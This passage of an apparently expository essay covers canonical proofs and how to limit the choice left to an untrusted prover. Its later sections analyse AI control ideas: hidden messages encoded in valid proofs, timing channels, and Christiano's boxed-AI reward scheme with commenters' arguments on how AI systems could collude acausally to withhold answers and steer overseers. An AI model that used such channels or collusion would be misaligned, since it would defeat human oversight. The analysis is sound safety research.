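The hitting set problem has the simplest proof. The input is two collections of sets, and the task is to find a set in the first that shares an element with every set in the second. For example, the first collection might list the languages each job applicant speaks, and the second the languages each client speaks. The canonical answer is the first applicant who shares a language with every client. The prover names that applicant and, for each client, a language the two share. For each earlier applicant, it names a client with whom that applicant shares no language. V only has to check these claims against the lists. If the lists have a million entries in total, V needs about a million steps, while checking every applicant against every client can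 take about a trillion.

A similar method works for many graph properties, such as "there is a vertex x such that for every vertex y there is a vertex z adjacent to both". If the property has k quantifiers (each "there is" or "for every") and the graph has m edges, the prover takes about m^(k−1) steps and V takes about m^(k−2). The theorem excludes properties whose quantifiers are k − 1 "there is" followed by one "for every".

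In the zero-weight triangle problem, each edge of a graph has a positive or negative weight, and the task is to find a triangle whose edge weights add up to 0. V again counts modulo a prime p, this time counting the triangles whose weights add up to 0 modulo p. Matrix multiplication does this in about p · n^ω steps, and there are about n³/p false alarms to check. The best p makes these two amounts equal, at n^((3+ω)/2), or about n^2.69. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives this time for the method, which is slightly better than the figure in the table. The prover uses the method to show that no zero-weight triangle has an earlier first vertex than the canonical answer. V can check the other two vertices itself in about n² steps.

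For k-cliques, the verifier V has no advantage when k is small. To find a clique of nine vertices, we can treat each clique of three vertices as a single point and look for a triangle of such points. With fast matrix multiplication, this method takes about n^(ωk/3) steps whenever k is a multiple of 3. Finding a clique is therefore slower than checking the proof for k = 9 (n^7.12 steps against n^6), but faster for k = 6 (n^4.74 against n^5) and k = 3 (n^2.37 against n³). Both the grouping and fast matrix multiplication date from before 1990, so the claim by Goemans and colleagues that V beats the best solver in every case was too strong when they made it.

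### One polynomial for a million counts

Two vectors of 0s and 1s are orthogonal if no position has a 1 in both. The task is to find an orthogonal pair among n vectors of length d. The obvious method compares all pairs, which takes about n²d steps. The canonical proof uses a check that Ryan Williams introduced in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (2016). With this check, V can compute how many of the other vectors are orthogonal to each vector without comparing each pair.

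Take the vectors (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and suppose we want to know how many of them are orthogonal to a vector (z₁, z₂). The following formula gives the number, with one term for each of the three vectors:

C(z₁, z₂) = (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) + (1 − z₁) + (1 − z₂)

Each term is 1 if the vector is orthogonal to (z₁, z₂) and 0 if it is not. V could evaluate C once for each vector, but with n vectors that would again take about n²d steps. So it combines all the evaluations into one polynomial P(x) in a single variable:

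1. V numbers the vectors 0, 1 and 2. It finds a polynomial that gives the first coordinate of vector x, which is 1 − x(x − 1)/2, and one that gives the second, which is (x − 1)².
2. Substituting these for z₁ and z₂ in C gives P(x), whose value at 0, 1 or 2 is the count for that vector.
3. The prover multiplies everything out and sends the coefficients: P(x) = −½x⁴ + 1½x³ − 1½x² + 1½x.
4. V picks a random number and evaluates both the prover's polynomial and the original formula there. At x = 3, for example, both give −9.
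5. If they agree, V computes the prover's polynomial at 0, 1 and 2 and gets 0, 1 and 1.

The first vector is not orthogonal to any of the others, so the canonical pair must start with the second. V then compares the second vector directly with the vectors before its claimed partner.

As in the sum-check protocol, a wrong polynomial almost certainly fails the test at a random point, as long as V picks the point after it receives the polynomial. (The real protocol does its arithmetic in a large finite field.)

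A fast method can evaluate a polynomial of degree about nd at n points in about nd steps. For a million vectors of length 100, that is about 100 million steps, while comparing all pairs takes about 100 trillion. The prover has to do more work than a solver that compares all pairs, because computing the coefficients takes about n²d² steps, or 100 times as many in this example.

### Delegating a fixed computation

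A client can also get a canonical answer by choosing a deterministic algorithm F and asking a stronger machine to run it on the input x. The machine returns F(x) with a proof that F produces this output. A claim that F outputs any other answer is false, even if that answer correctly solves the original problem. The machine doesn't need to prove separately that no earlier answer exists.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum constructed proofs of this kind in 2008. The prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in quasi-linear time, meaning linear up to logarithmic factors (Jin 2024, *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*). The method works for shallow computations, which take few parallel steps, and the number of messages grows with the number of those steps. In 2016, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum found a proof with a constant number of messages for polynomial-time computations that use at most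 n^0.499 memory.

The 3-SUM problem meets both conditions. F can test all triples in order, storing only its current position, and return the first that adds up to 0. V then needs about n steps, fewer than the n^1.5 of the proof without coins. But this F takes n³ steps before work on the proof begins. For lists of a million numbers, that is 10^18 steps, while the prover in the direct proof needs about 10^12. A faster F would reduce the difference, but it would also have to be shallow or use little memory.

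Delegation is simpler than a direct proof if such an F exists, the prover has the resources to run it and prove the result, and the client is willing to exchange messages and toss coins. One general method then covers many problems, whereas a direct proof requires a new idea for each. Goemans and colleagues note that theoretical work on delegation has led to several working systems.

With a direct proof, V's check doesn't depend on how the prover found the answer, so the prover can use any solver, including a randomized one or a better one that appears later. With delegation, changing the algorithm may change the canonical answer, and whoever writes F decides what that answer is. F must also be deterministic. If the only practical solver is randomized, someone has to fix its random bits and may be able to influence the result by choosing them. These two delegation theorems don't cover the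 usual solvers for linear programming, which are neither shallow nor memory-efficient, but a dual solution certifies the answer whatever method the prover used.

### Faster solvers since 2020

When Goemans and colleagues published their proofs, most researchers believed that 3-SUM takes about n² steps and the zero-weight triangle problem about n³, apart from factors smaller than any power of n. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both beliefs with algorithms that solve 3-SUM in n^1.9992 steps and find zero-weight triangles in n^2.9983. The algorithms are based on a method discovered by Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic. Claude also checked the main results with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) gives a shorter argument, and *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan,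 Itakura and colleagues, 2026) solves 3-SUM by a different method.

The verifiers are still much faster. For lists of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n². Ignoring constants, the new algorithm would halve the number of steps only once lists reach 2^1250 numbers, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the constants as enormous. To beat V, a solver would have to run in less than n^1.5 time for 3-SUM, or less than about n^2.69 for zero-weight triangles. Chan and colleagues mention several improvements that appeared within days, but call them small.

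There is now less reason to expect the gap to last. Before October 2026, a widely held hypothesis implied that no algorithm for 3-SUM could run in close to n^1.5 time. Now the gap exists only because nobody has found a faster algorithm.

The new results also cast doubt on a corollary in the earlier paper, where Goemans and colleagues claim the same times as for 3-SUM for deciding whether three of n given points lie on one line. 3-SUM can be turned into this problem, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that the reduction does not work in reverse, and that it is still open whether the points problem can be solved in much less than n² steps. Without a reverse reduction, a proof for 3-SUM does not automatically give one for points on a line.

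The running time of the 2018 linear programming solver depends on the exponent of matrix multiplication, which has hardly changed, so V's advantage over that solver is about the same as before.

The new method does not speed up solving orthogonal vectors. The best known solver is still only slightly faster than n² when the vectors are longer than a constant times log n, while V takes about nd steps, as long as reading the input. This advantage depends on coins, because without them no known way of checking that a list contains no orthogonal pair is faster than solving the problem. Carmosino and colleagues had already used this difference in 2016 to argue that 3-SUM is probably not as hard as orthogonal vectors. They conjectured that, without coins, no kind of proof lets V confirm that a formula is unsatisfiable much faster than by trying all assignments. If they are right, no deterministic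 reduction of the usual kind can reduce orthogonal vectors to 3-SUM.

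## What can a prover still choose once the answer is fixed?

With a canonical proof, a prover can get only one answer accepted, apart from a small chance of error, but it still decides which messages to send, when to send them and whether to respond at all. Goemans and colleagues write that a central authority with such a proof would have "no choice in which parameter to broadcast", but this applies only to the parameter. The remaining choices matter to a user who wants to limit how much an untrusted AI system can decide.

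A party that can pick any of N options has log₂ N bits of choice. There are roughly 2^990 primes of 1,000 bits, so a supplier that may return any of them has about 990 bits of choice. A supplier that must return the canonical prime has no choice over the prime itself.

### The messages

Canonical soundness restricts the verifier's output but not the prover's messages. Goldwasser and colleagues note that they neither assume nor guarantee that only one prover strategy convinces the verifier.

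The prover in Goemans and colleagues' canonical proof for 3-SUM may use any prime that keeps the list of false alarms short, and more than half of the first n^1.5 primes do. For lists of a million numbers, the prover can choose from at least 500 million primes, or about 29 bits of choice. It picks a prime for each of the three numbers in the answer, so it has about 87 bits of choice in total unless the verifier checks the second and third cases itself.

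The prover has far more choice in the order of the list. A billion false alarms can be listed in about 2^(28 billion) orders, all of which pass V's checks. V can remove this choice by requiring sorted order, which also makes it easy to check that no triple appears twice.

V can take the choice of prime away from the prover. After the prover sends its answer, V draws a random prime from the same range and counts the triples whose sum is a multiple of it, as it has to do anyway. If there are too many, V draws again. When the prover's answer is canonical, this takes fewer than two draws on average. V then sends the prime, and only one sorted list will pass, because the list has to contain every triple that V counted. The proof now takes three messages instead of one, and V has to toss coins.

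Other canonical proofs leave similar choices:

- **Linear programming:** the prover certifies its solution with a solution to the dual program, and there may be many of these. If the same constraint appears twice, the prover can divide the weight between the two copies in any proportion.
- **Hitting set:** for each job applicant before the canonical one, the prover names a client with whom that applicant shares no language. If 1,000 earlier applicants have four such clients each, the prover has 2,000 bits of choice.
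- **Orthogonal vectors:** V accepts only one polynomial, except with small probability, but the prover also supplies an irreducible polynomial that defines the field for V's arithmetic. V could instead compute a canonical one with Rai's algorithm.
- **Graph isomorphism:** in the protocol where V works with automorphisms, the prover may send any isomorphism. For two graphs with 20 vertices and all possible edges, that is about 61 bits.

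### Refusals, delays and errors

The prover can always make V reject, which gives it one bit of choice per question and up to 2^q patterns of answers and refusals over q questions. With 20 questions, there are about a million patterns.

V can limit the number of patterns. If it stops asking after the first refusal, only q + 1 patterns remain, so 1,000 questions leave the prover about 10 bits of choice instead of 1,000. If it sends all the questions together and accepts either every answer or none, there are two patterns, which is one bit. But then the user loses all 1,000 answers if one proof fails, and no question can depend on the answer to another.

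If the prover refuses to answer, V can find the canonical answer itself for problems it could solve alone, such as 3-SUM. The user then always gets the same answer, but can tell from the delay that the prover refused, unless V always waits that long before answering.

The prover also chooses when to reply. If V allows one minute and its clock counts milliseconds, a reply can arrive at any of 60,000 moments, so its timing can carry about 16 bits of information. V can hide the timing from the user by releasing its result only at the end of the minute and treating a late reply as a refusal.

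Canonical soundness also allows a small chance that V accepts a different answer. If V has reduced this chance to 2^(−40) per attempt, a prover that tries a million times has at most about a one in a million chance of succeeding at least once. This bound grows with the number of attempts, even on the same question, so V has to limit how often the prover may try again after a rejection. The one-message proofs for 3-SUM, linear programming and hitting set use no randomness and have no error.

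If a rule permits k answers to each question, the prover has log₂ k bits of choice per question, and these add up. With two permitted answers, 1,000 questions can give the prover 1,000 bits of choice.

### Who sets the rule?

A program can return the same answer every time and still leave its author free to choose which correct answer that is. Suppose someone needs a number that has no square root modulo 17. Any of the eight non-residues will do, and an author who prefers 11 can write a program that always prints 11. Every user gets the same correct answer, but the author used three bits of choice when writing the program, and running it again will not reveal this.

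The same is true for many inputs, because the author can build in any function s that gives a correct answer for each input. If 1,000 inputs have eight correct answers each, there are 8^1000 such functions, which gives the author 3,000 bits of choice. A supplier that picks each answer when asked also has 3,000 bits of choice.

A short program restricts its author somewhat, because there are only 2^L programs of L bits. But this hardly limits an AI model with billions of parameters, even one that always gives the same reply to the same question.

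To restrict the supplier, the questioner has to fix a rule in advance and demand a proof that the supplier followed it. Without the proof, the supplier can return any correct answer and claim it is canonical. The questioner must set the rule because the supplier could otherwise truthfully prove that it followed a rule of its own choosing. If the questioner asks for the smallest non-residue modulo 17, the only acceptable answer is 3, which V can confirm by testing 1, 2 and 3.

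If a questioner lets the supplier pick one of r rules for fixing the answer, the supplier has up to log₂ r bits of choice. For instance, a supplier that can pick either the smallest or the largest non-residue modulo 17 has one bit of choice, since the answer can be 3 or 14. If the supplier cannot change the rule later, it makes this choice only once, however many questions follow.

The rule also has to cover how the input is written. In 3-SUM, the canonical answer depends on the order of the numbers in the lists. In the earlier example, A is 1, 6, 8 and the canonical answer is (6, 3, −9). If A is written as 8, 6, 1, the answer becomes (8, 2, −10). A supplier that prepares the input therefore regains some choice over the answer, unless the questioner sorts the lists first.

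Graphs are harder to standardize because nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for canonical labeling. The questioner would have to number the vertices, or at least make sure the supplier doesn't number them.

### Proofs that prescribe every message

Unambiguous interactive proofs fix the prover's messages as well as the result. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, the revised version of a paper from 2016, define them for yes-or-no questions. Such a proof comes with a prescribed prover, a deterministic program whose messages depend only on the input and on what V has sent so far. Two conditions must hold for every input, whether the right answer is yes or no:

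- Prescribed completeness: if the prover follows the prescribed program, V always outputs the right answer.
- ε-unambiguity: if the prover departs from the program, V outputs ⊥ with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability is over the coins that V has yet to toss at the first departure, so the guarantee holds whatever happened in earlier rounds.

In an ordinary proof, soundness concerns only false claims, and the prover may argue for a true claim in any way that V accepts. In an unambiguous proof, V almost always rejects a prover that departs from its prescribed program, even if the claim is true. This also covers false claims, because when the right answer is no, the program's first message is a signal to reject, and a prover that argues for yes has already departed from the program.

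The transcript may still differ from run to run because V tosses new coins each time. But the prover has no choice about what an accepted transcript contains, except with probability ε.

Reingold and colleagues prove that the sum-check protocol is unambiguous. To see why, take the formula "a or b" again, and suppose the prover claims that (0, 1) is the first satisfying assignment, which is true. The only earlier assignment is (0, 0), so V works with the polynomial (1 − a)(1 − b)(a + b − ab). Its values at the four assignments are all 0, and the prover correctly claims that they add up to 0. It then departs from the prescribed messages:

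1. The prescribed first message is the sum over b = 0 and b = 1, which is a − a². The prover sends the polynomial 0 instead. Its values at 0 and 1 also add up to 0, so it passes V's check.
2. V replaces a with a random number, say 3. The prescribed polynomial equals −6 there, but the prover's equals 0. The prover now has to defend a false claim, although it started with a true one.
3. The prescribed second message is −2(1 − b)(3 − 2b). Its values at 0 and 1 add up to −6, so V, which expects 0, would reject it. The prover has to send another wrong polynomial.
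4. V replaces b with a random number and evaluates the original polynomial itself. The result almost certainly differs from the prover's, and V rejects.

If V calculates modulo a prime near one billion, about 10^18 polynomials of degree at most 2 pass the check in the first step. Only one of them lets the prover continue without relying on luck, so the prover has less choice than the 60 bits it seems to have.

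In general, with m variables that each have degree at most t, ε is at most tm divided by the size of the field. For 100 variables, degree 10 and a field of 10^18 numbers, the chance that a departure by the prover goes undetected is at most 1 in 10^15.

The hidden-choice test for graphs is also unambiguous, since V accepts only one reply to each shuffled graph. A canonical proof for graph isomorphism can therefore fix the whole transcript if the prover sends the first isomorphism and then takes hidden-choice tests, with V rejecting after any wrong reply. V can use this protocol instead of the one that leaves the prover up to 61 bits of choice.

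Reingold and colleagues note that the delegation protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum is also unambiguous. A client that delegates a fixed shallow computation can therefore hold the prover to both a single answer and the prescribed messages, apart from a small probability of error.

### What the stronger guarantee costs

V cannot reduce ε by repeating the proof. Repetition works against false claims because the prover has to cheat successfully every time. But a prover with a true claim can follow the program in every repetition except one and choose its messages freely there, so its chance of deviating undetected stays the same. In the sum-check protocol, V can use a larger field instead, which adds little work because each extra bit per number halves ε. For unambiguous proofs in general, Reingold and colleagues say that ε can be reduced with an overhead roughly exponential in the number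 of rounds.

Unambiguity also conflicts with secrecy. A zero-knowledge proof convinces V that a claim is true without revealing anything else. The prover achieves this by making random choices in its messages, so V must accept many different messages, which leaves the prover some choice in what it sends.

One-message unambiguous proofs without randomness exist exactly for the NP questions in which every true claim has a single valid proof. Nobody knows whether all NP questions have such proofs. For other questions, fixing the messages may require a longer conversation or a more powerful prover.

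On the other hand, unambiguity makes it possible to check many claims for much less than the cost of checking each one separately. This is why Reingold and colleagues introduced it. They explain the idea for k claims that each have only one valid proof, written in a format that lets V detect a false proof by reading a few random positions:

1. The prover writes the k proofs as the rows of a table and sends a short checksum for each column.
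2. V picks a few columns at random, and the prover reveals them. V compares them with the checksums and tests each row at those positions.
3. V picks some rows at random, and the prover sends them in full.

If the prover has altered only a few rows, the checksums determine their contents before the prover learns which columns V will read. The test in the second step then catches a false proof. If the prover has altered many rows, V probably picks one of them in the third step. V can recognize the alteration even in a row with a true claim, because that claim has only one valid proof. If it had several, the prover could switch between them without V noticing.

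With 10,000 claims, the prover sends the equivalent of about 100 full proofs instead of 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors and the short replies in the second step. Repeating the process on smaller and smaller sets of rows reduces the communication further.

For interactive proofs, the original method still needed communication at least proportional to k. In October 2025, Berger, Goyal and colleagues reduced this dependence on k to a power of log k in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs*. If one proof takes ℓ rounds of a bits each, their method proves k claims in about ℓ rounds of aℓ bits each, up to powers of log k and an additional term that depends on ℓ. The unspecified powers matter in practice. For a million claims, log₂ k is about 20, and a factor of 20^5 would be larger than the factor of a million that the method is supposed to save.

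The combined proof is itself unambiguous, and V accepts all k claims or none. It therefore fixes the prover's messages and leaves the prover only one binary choice, whether to refuse the whole batch. However, the method requires V's coins to be public, so it does not cover the hidden-choice test for graphs.

### Releasing only the answer

A simpler way to keep the prover's choice of messages from reaching the user is to have a trusted checker run V, delete the transcript, and release only the canonical answer or ⊥. In the one-message proof for 3-SUM, the prover can still pick any of 500 million primes, but nobody outside the checker learns which one.

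This works with every canonical proof, including those for linear programming and hitting set, and the proof need not be unambiguous. But the checker must release nothing else. If it also reports which of seven checks failed, there are eight possible outcomes, and the prover may have three bits of choice instead of one. The checker should also release its results at fixed times and carry no record of earlier messages into a new question.

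The user has to trust the checker, and nobody can repeat the check once the transcript is gone. This is a loss for one-message proofs whose verifier uses no randomness, since anyone could verify a stored proof years later. The loss is smaller for interactive proofs. For example, a stored sum-check transcript convinces only people who trust that V chose each random number after receiving the prover's message.

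With an unambiguous proof, V can publish accepted transcripts without letting the prover choose what they contain. V should still discard rejected transcripts, because the prover can put anything it likes in them.

Together, these measures can remove most of the supplier's choice. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions that have a million correct answers each. If any correct answer is accepted, the system has about 20,000 bits of choice. If a checker releases only canonical answers and refusals at fixed times, at most 1,000 bits remain, apart from the small probability of error. About 10 bits remain if the checker also stops after the first refusal, and one bit remains if it accepts either all the answers or none.

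| What the prover can choose | How much choice it has | What removes or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| One of N correct answers | log₂ N bits per question | A rule that the questioner fixes in advance, with a canonical proof |
| One of k permitted answers | log₂ k bits per question | A rule that permits only one |
| One of r rules | log₂ r bits, once | The questioner sets the rule, including how to write the input |
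| Its messages | Depends on the proof; about 29 bits for one prime in 3-SUM | An unambiguous proof, or a trusted checker that discards the transcript |
| Whether to answer | 1 bit per question | V finds the answer itself, if it can; otherwise, stopping after the first refusal leaves log₂(q + 1) bits, and accepting all answers or none leaves 1 bit |
| When to reply | About 16 bits for a one-minute limit measured in milliseconds | Releasing results at fixed times |
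| Whether to try a noncanonical answer | Succeeds with a small probability per attempt | A proof without error, or more repetitions and a limit on attempts |

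## Could incentives hold an untrusted AI to the canonical answer?

A canonical proof has to show that no earlier answer exists, and for satisfiability there is probably no short way to do this. An alternative is to reward the AI for finding the earliest answer it can. Paul Christiano described such a scheme in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), seven years before Goldwasser and colleagues defined pseudodeterministic proofs, but eventually concluded that it does not work. The scheme fails at the step a canonical proof would cover, which is showing that no earlier answer exists.

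### Correct, but chosen to do harm

Suppose people ask a very capable and hostile AI system for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written so that a simple program can check every step. The program would reject an invalid proof, but any provable theorem has many valid proofs, and the system can pick one for its effect on the reader. Christiano worried that a valid proof could also encode a threat that tricks people into giving the system more influence. If a proof has 1,000 steps that can each be written in two ways, the system has 1,000 bits of choice, enough for a hidden message of about 125 characters.

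The aim is therefore to remove what jimrandomh, a commenter on the post, called the "degrees of freedom besides correctness".

### One bit from each system

In Christiano's scheme, the AI system can communicate only with a checker, a simple program that people trust. The system may send the checker a proof, but people learn only whether the checker received a valid proof of the kind they asked for. The checker accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports at the end of that period, so the system cannot signal through its timing.

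People reward the system after a "yes" and destroy it after a "no". Either way, they put the next question to a new system. They first ask for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until they get a "yes". Then they determine the proof itself, one bit at a time.

Suppose the only valid proofs are the strings 0110, 1001 and 1100. The middle column of the table gives the replies of systems that send a valid string whenever they can, and the last column gives those of systems whose goal is for people to end up with 1001.

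| Question | If all systems are honest | If the systems want 1001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Length 1, 2 or 3? No, three times | Length 1, 2 or 3? No, three times |
| 4 | Length 4? Yes | Length 4? Yes |
| 5 | Starts with 0? Yes | Starts with 0? **No (false)** |
| 6 | Starts with 00? No | Starts with 1? Yes |
| 7 | Starts with 01? Yes | Starts with 10? Yes |
| 8 | Starts with 010? No | Starts with 100? Yes |
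| 9 | Starts with 011? Yes | Starts with 1000? No |
| 10 | Is it 0110? Yes | Is it 1001? Yes |

Honest systems lead people to 0110, the shortest and lexicographically first valid string. No system picked this string, but it could still be harmful by chance. Christiano noted that the scheme gives no protection if most correct answers are dangerous, as they would be if almost every cure for cancer also wiped out humanity.

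By Christiano's count, the scheme takes about two questions per bit, so a proof of a million bits would take 38 years at ten minutes per question. He also sketched a faster version that finds a proof of a trillion bits with about 80 questions, or in about 13 hours. About 40 of these questions are used to find the proof's length by binary search. The rest are used to find how many random constraints people can add before no valid proof is left, where each constraint rules out about half of all strings. In the example, the constraint "the first two bits contain an even number of 1s" leaves only 1100. Once only one valid proof satisfies all the constraints, the checker can safely let the last system's whole message through.

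This is close to Valiant and Vazirani's method for satisfiability, and it has the same limitation. Christiano acknowledged in the comments that it returns a random proof, not the lexicographically first one. The systems still cannot influence which proof is left.

### What a "no" rests on

People can accept a "yes" without trusting the system, because the checker has verified a valid string. A "no" can mean that no such string exists, that the system failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it. People cannot tell these cases apart, so they have to punish every "no", including the true ones. In the honest run, they destroy five of the ten systems, though none of the five could have done anything to prevent it.

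*The NP genie* (Aaronson, 2018) imagines a genie that can answer only by pointing to evidence that anyone can check. If the genie offers none, Aaronson writes, this is valuable information because it means no such evidence exists. The inference is sound if the genie always provides evidence when it can. With a hostile system, the reward has to ensure that it does.

Christiano argued that a system with a valid string can get the reward by sending it, and is destroyed if it does not. So it will send the string if it cares more about its own reward than about anything that might happen later. He suggested building a system whose only goal is that people press a reward button before they press a punishment button. He thought this would be far easier than giving a system goals that match human values.

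One false reply is enough to defeat the scheme, as the last column of the table shows. The fifth system has 0110 but withholds it, and every other reply is true. To steer people to 1100 instead, two systems would have to withhold a string. If there were a million valid strings of the same length, spread evenly like the leaves of a binary tree, steering people to any particular one would take at most 20 false replies, and about 10 on average.

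The longer the proof the systems choose, the more of them lose their reward. People ask about each length in turn, and a valid proof can usually be padded, so the systems would have to give a false "no" at every length from the shortest proof up to the one they want. If a hidden message needed 1,000 extra bits, about 1,000 systems would lose their reward.

### Would one system sacrifice itself for the others?

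Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in the comments that the systems could cooperate without exchanging messages. He referred to timeless decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others who reason the same way will reach the same decision. Each system could work out that others are in the same position and predict what they will do. cousin_it agreed and added that a system could infer from its own programming that people run many AI systems in boxes.

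Christiano replied that he had never relied on keeping the systems from coordinating. A system that withholds a proof gets its worst possible outcome, and nothing later systems do can make up for that. jimrandomh made the same point by comparing the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who both cooperate do better than two who both defect. Here, a system that puts avoiding punishment above everything prefers universal honesty to universal lying, so the others have nothing to offer it. But jimrandomh doubted that a real system would have such preferences. It might accept punishment if it expected a later system to take over the world and somehow undo that punishment.

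Vladimir Nesov asked why the scheme was needed, since people who can make a system honest can ask it in plain English for the shortest proof. Christiano replied that people can reward honesty only if they can recognize it. A system that sends 1001 and calls it the first valid string would get its reward. Under the scheme, people can end up with 1001 only if at least one system gives up its reward.

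In a comment on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, jsteinhardt described how the systems might agree on a target without communicating. Each could commit to the lexicographically first proof that contains a harmful message, and reply "no" whenever its question led away from that proof. Every system can work out this target alone, because it is as well defined as the one people are looking for. As remedies, jsteinhardt suggested giving the systems conflicting goals, or asking only questions that have a single answer.

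About two years later, Wei Dai raised the objection that Christiano accepted. A system might commit itself to cooperating before it has looked for a proof, when it does not yet know whether it will be among the winners or the losers. Wei Dai pointed to a puzzle in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. One AI system wants paperclips and another wants staples, and a digit of pi that neither has computed decides which of them controls the universe:

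- If the digit is odd, the paperclip system has control, and the universe can produce 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples.
- If the digit is even, the staple system has control, and the universe can produce 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples.

Before computing the digit, both would agree that whoever gets control should hand it over. Each would then have an even chance of getting 10^20 of what it wants, instead of 10^10. But once the paperclip system learns that the digit is odd, it gets nothing it wants by keeping the agreement. The puzzle is whether it should still keep it.

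In both runs in the table, people destroy five systems and reward five, because the number of "no" replies depends only on the length of the final string and how many 1s it contains. A system that settles on a policy before it knows which of the ten questions it will get therefore has a one in two chance of being destroyed, whether the group is honest or steers people to 1001. Even a system that puts survival first then has no survival reason to prefer honesty, so it will choose based on whatever it wants next. This means jimrandomh's assumption about preferences does not help against systems that choose in this way. It does help if each system decides only after seeing its question, since the fifth system would then save itself by sending 0110.

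Christiano revised the post twice. In the first revision, he conceded that the argument depends on proving what a rational agent will do, which nobody knows how to do. He compared it to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a smaller, visible sum alone. Whatever the box contains, taking both sums gives you more, yet people who leave the smaller sum usually end up richer. Christiano rejected the argument for taking both, but his scheme relied on the similar argument that whatever the other systems do, this one is better off sending its proof. In the second revision, he wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all" and referred readers to Wei Dai and cousin_it.

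This doesn't show that actual AI systems would sacrifice themselves for one another, and nobody in the discussion tested whether they would. But the scheme was supposed to be safe with a system far more intelligent than its users, so it needs more than the hope that the system will reason in a way that makes the scheme work.

### Replacing the reward with a proof

Another commenter, apophenia, pointed to the same gap using complexity theory. A system can prove that a formula is satisfiable, but as far as anyone knows, it can't generally prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so each unproved "no" gives the system a bit it can choose.

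A pseudodeterministic proof closes this gap. In the example, it would have to show that the five "no" replies in the honest run are correct, meaning that no valid string is shorter than four bits or starts with 00 or 010. People would then not need to know the system's goals or whether it cooperates with others, though it could still refuse to answer.

How hard this is depends on the kind of answer. Without a limit on length, no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a formal proof. If the proof is limited to L symbols and we measure the checker's running time against L, the question is in NP, because a proof of that length is itself the evidence for "yes". A "no" is a coNP claim. In standard formal systems the question is NP-complete, because the statement "this formula has a satisfying assignment" has a short proof when it is true and no proof when it is false.

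We can infer from the collapse theorem that no general replacement for the reward is likely to exist, though the discussion of Christiano's post does not mention the theorem. The scheme was meant for every problem whose answers a program can check, including satisfiability. If all such problems had constant-round canonical proofs, under any rule for choosing the answer, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

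A longer interaction, such as the sum-check protocol, avoids the collapse but seems to require a far more powerful prover. In Christiano's scheme, a system only has to send a proof it has found.

This also means the two methods define the canonical answer differently. A pseudodeterministic proof leads to the first answer that exists, while the reward can at best lead to the first one the systems can find. A more capable system might find a shorter proof. Even an honest run can go wrong if the fifth system overlooks 0110, and people would then see the same replies as in the last column of the table.

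They could reduce this risk by putting each question to several systems and accepting a "yes" from any of them. A valid string would then go unreported only if every system missed or withheld it. The protocol with two opposed provers similarly needs only one honest and able prover. But using several systems offers no protection if they all follow the same policy.

### Asking for the shortest proof directly

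Oscar Cunningham suggested in the comments that a single question might be enough. The system would send a solution and a proof that no shorter one exists. The checker would verify both and show people only the solution. The proof has to stay hidden because the system could write it in many ways, and so could encode a message in it.

Christiano doubted that a system could supply such a proof. He wrote that a hundred clever people working for a hundred years might well prove the Riemann hypothesis, but they would hardly be able to show that their proof was the shortest. Other commenters pointed out that they could always do so by checking every shorter string. Christiano agreed, but thought there was probably no proof of minimality short enough for a checker to read. He related the general question to whether P equals NP. It seems closer to whether NP equals coNP, since the proof of minimality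 only has to be easy to check, not easy to find.

The idea came up again when Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle AI. "Oracle" here has its AI safety meaning, an AI system that can only answer questions, rather than the imaginary subroutine of complexity theory. One reply proposed making the oracle prove to an ordinary proof checker that its proof was the shortest, without ever showing people that second proof.

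Asking for the shortest answer can still leave several. All three valid strings in the example are four bits long, so the oracle could convey about 1.6 bits of information by choosing among them. The request must also include a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the lexicographically first string.

A less demanding way to limit the oracle's choice is to accept only answers from a random subset of all possible answers. The subset is small enough that it probably contains no dangerous answers, but large enough to contain some of the harmless ones, which are far more numerous.

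### Oracles with few possible answers

People can also limit how much an oracle can output. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a low-bandwidth oracle that must choose its answer from a short list that people wrote in advance. In the most extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". If people can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, the list can instead contain all messages shorter than that.

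Such an oracle can answer questions for which no canonical proof is possible, such as which of 32 companies will have the best-performing stock next week. After the week, people reward the oracle according to the result. The oracle has at most five bits of choice, but it can use them as it likes. A canonical proof leaves no choice over the answer, even if the answer is a million bits long.

A prediction, unlike the answer to a mathematical question, can also affect whether it turns out to be correct. If investors buy a stock because the oracle named it, the prediction may come true for that reason alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

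They also require that the oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are harmless one by one but dangerous together. The same can happen with several oracles. Suppose people consider any five-bit message safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so each answer takes ten bits. They could get five bits from one oracle and five from another. This is safe if they can verify the first half and reward the first oracle before they run the second. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. Once people read it and release both oracles, each oracle gets a higher reward than it would have for an honest answer.

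Christiano's scheme only partly meets this condition. People settle each system's reward before they ask the next question, and the checker verifies every "yes" immediately. But nobody can verify a "no", and the next question depends on that answer.

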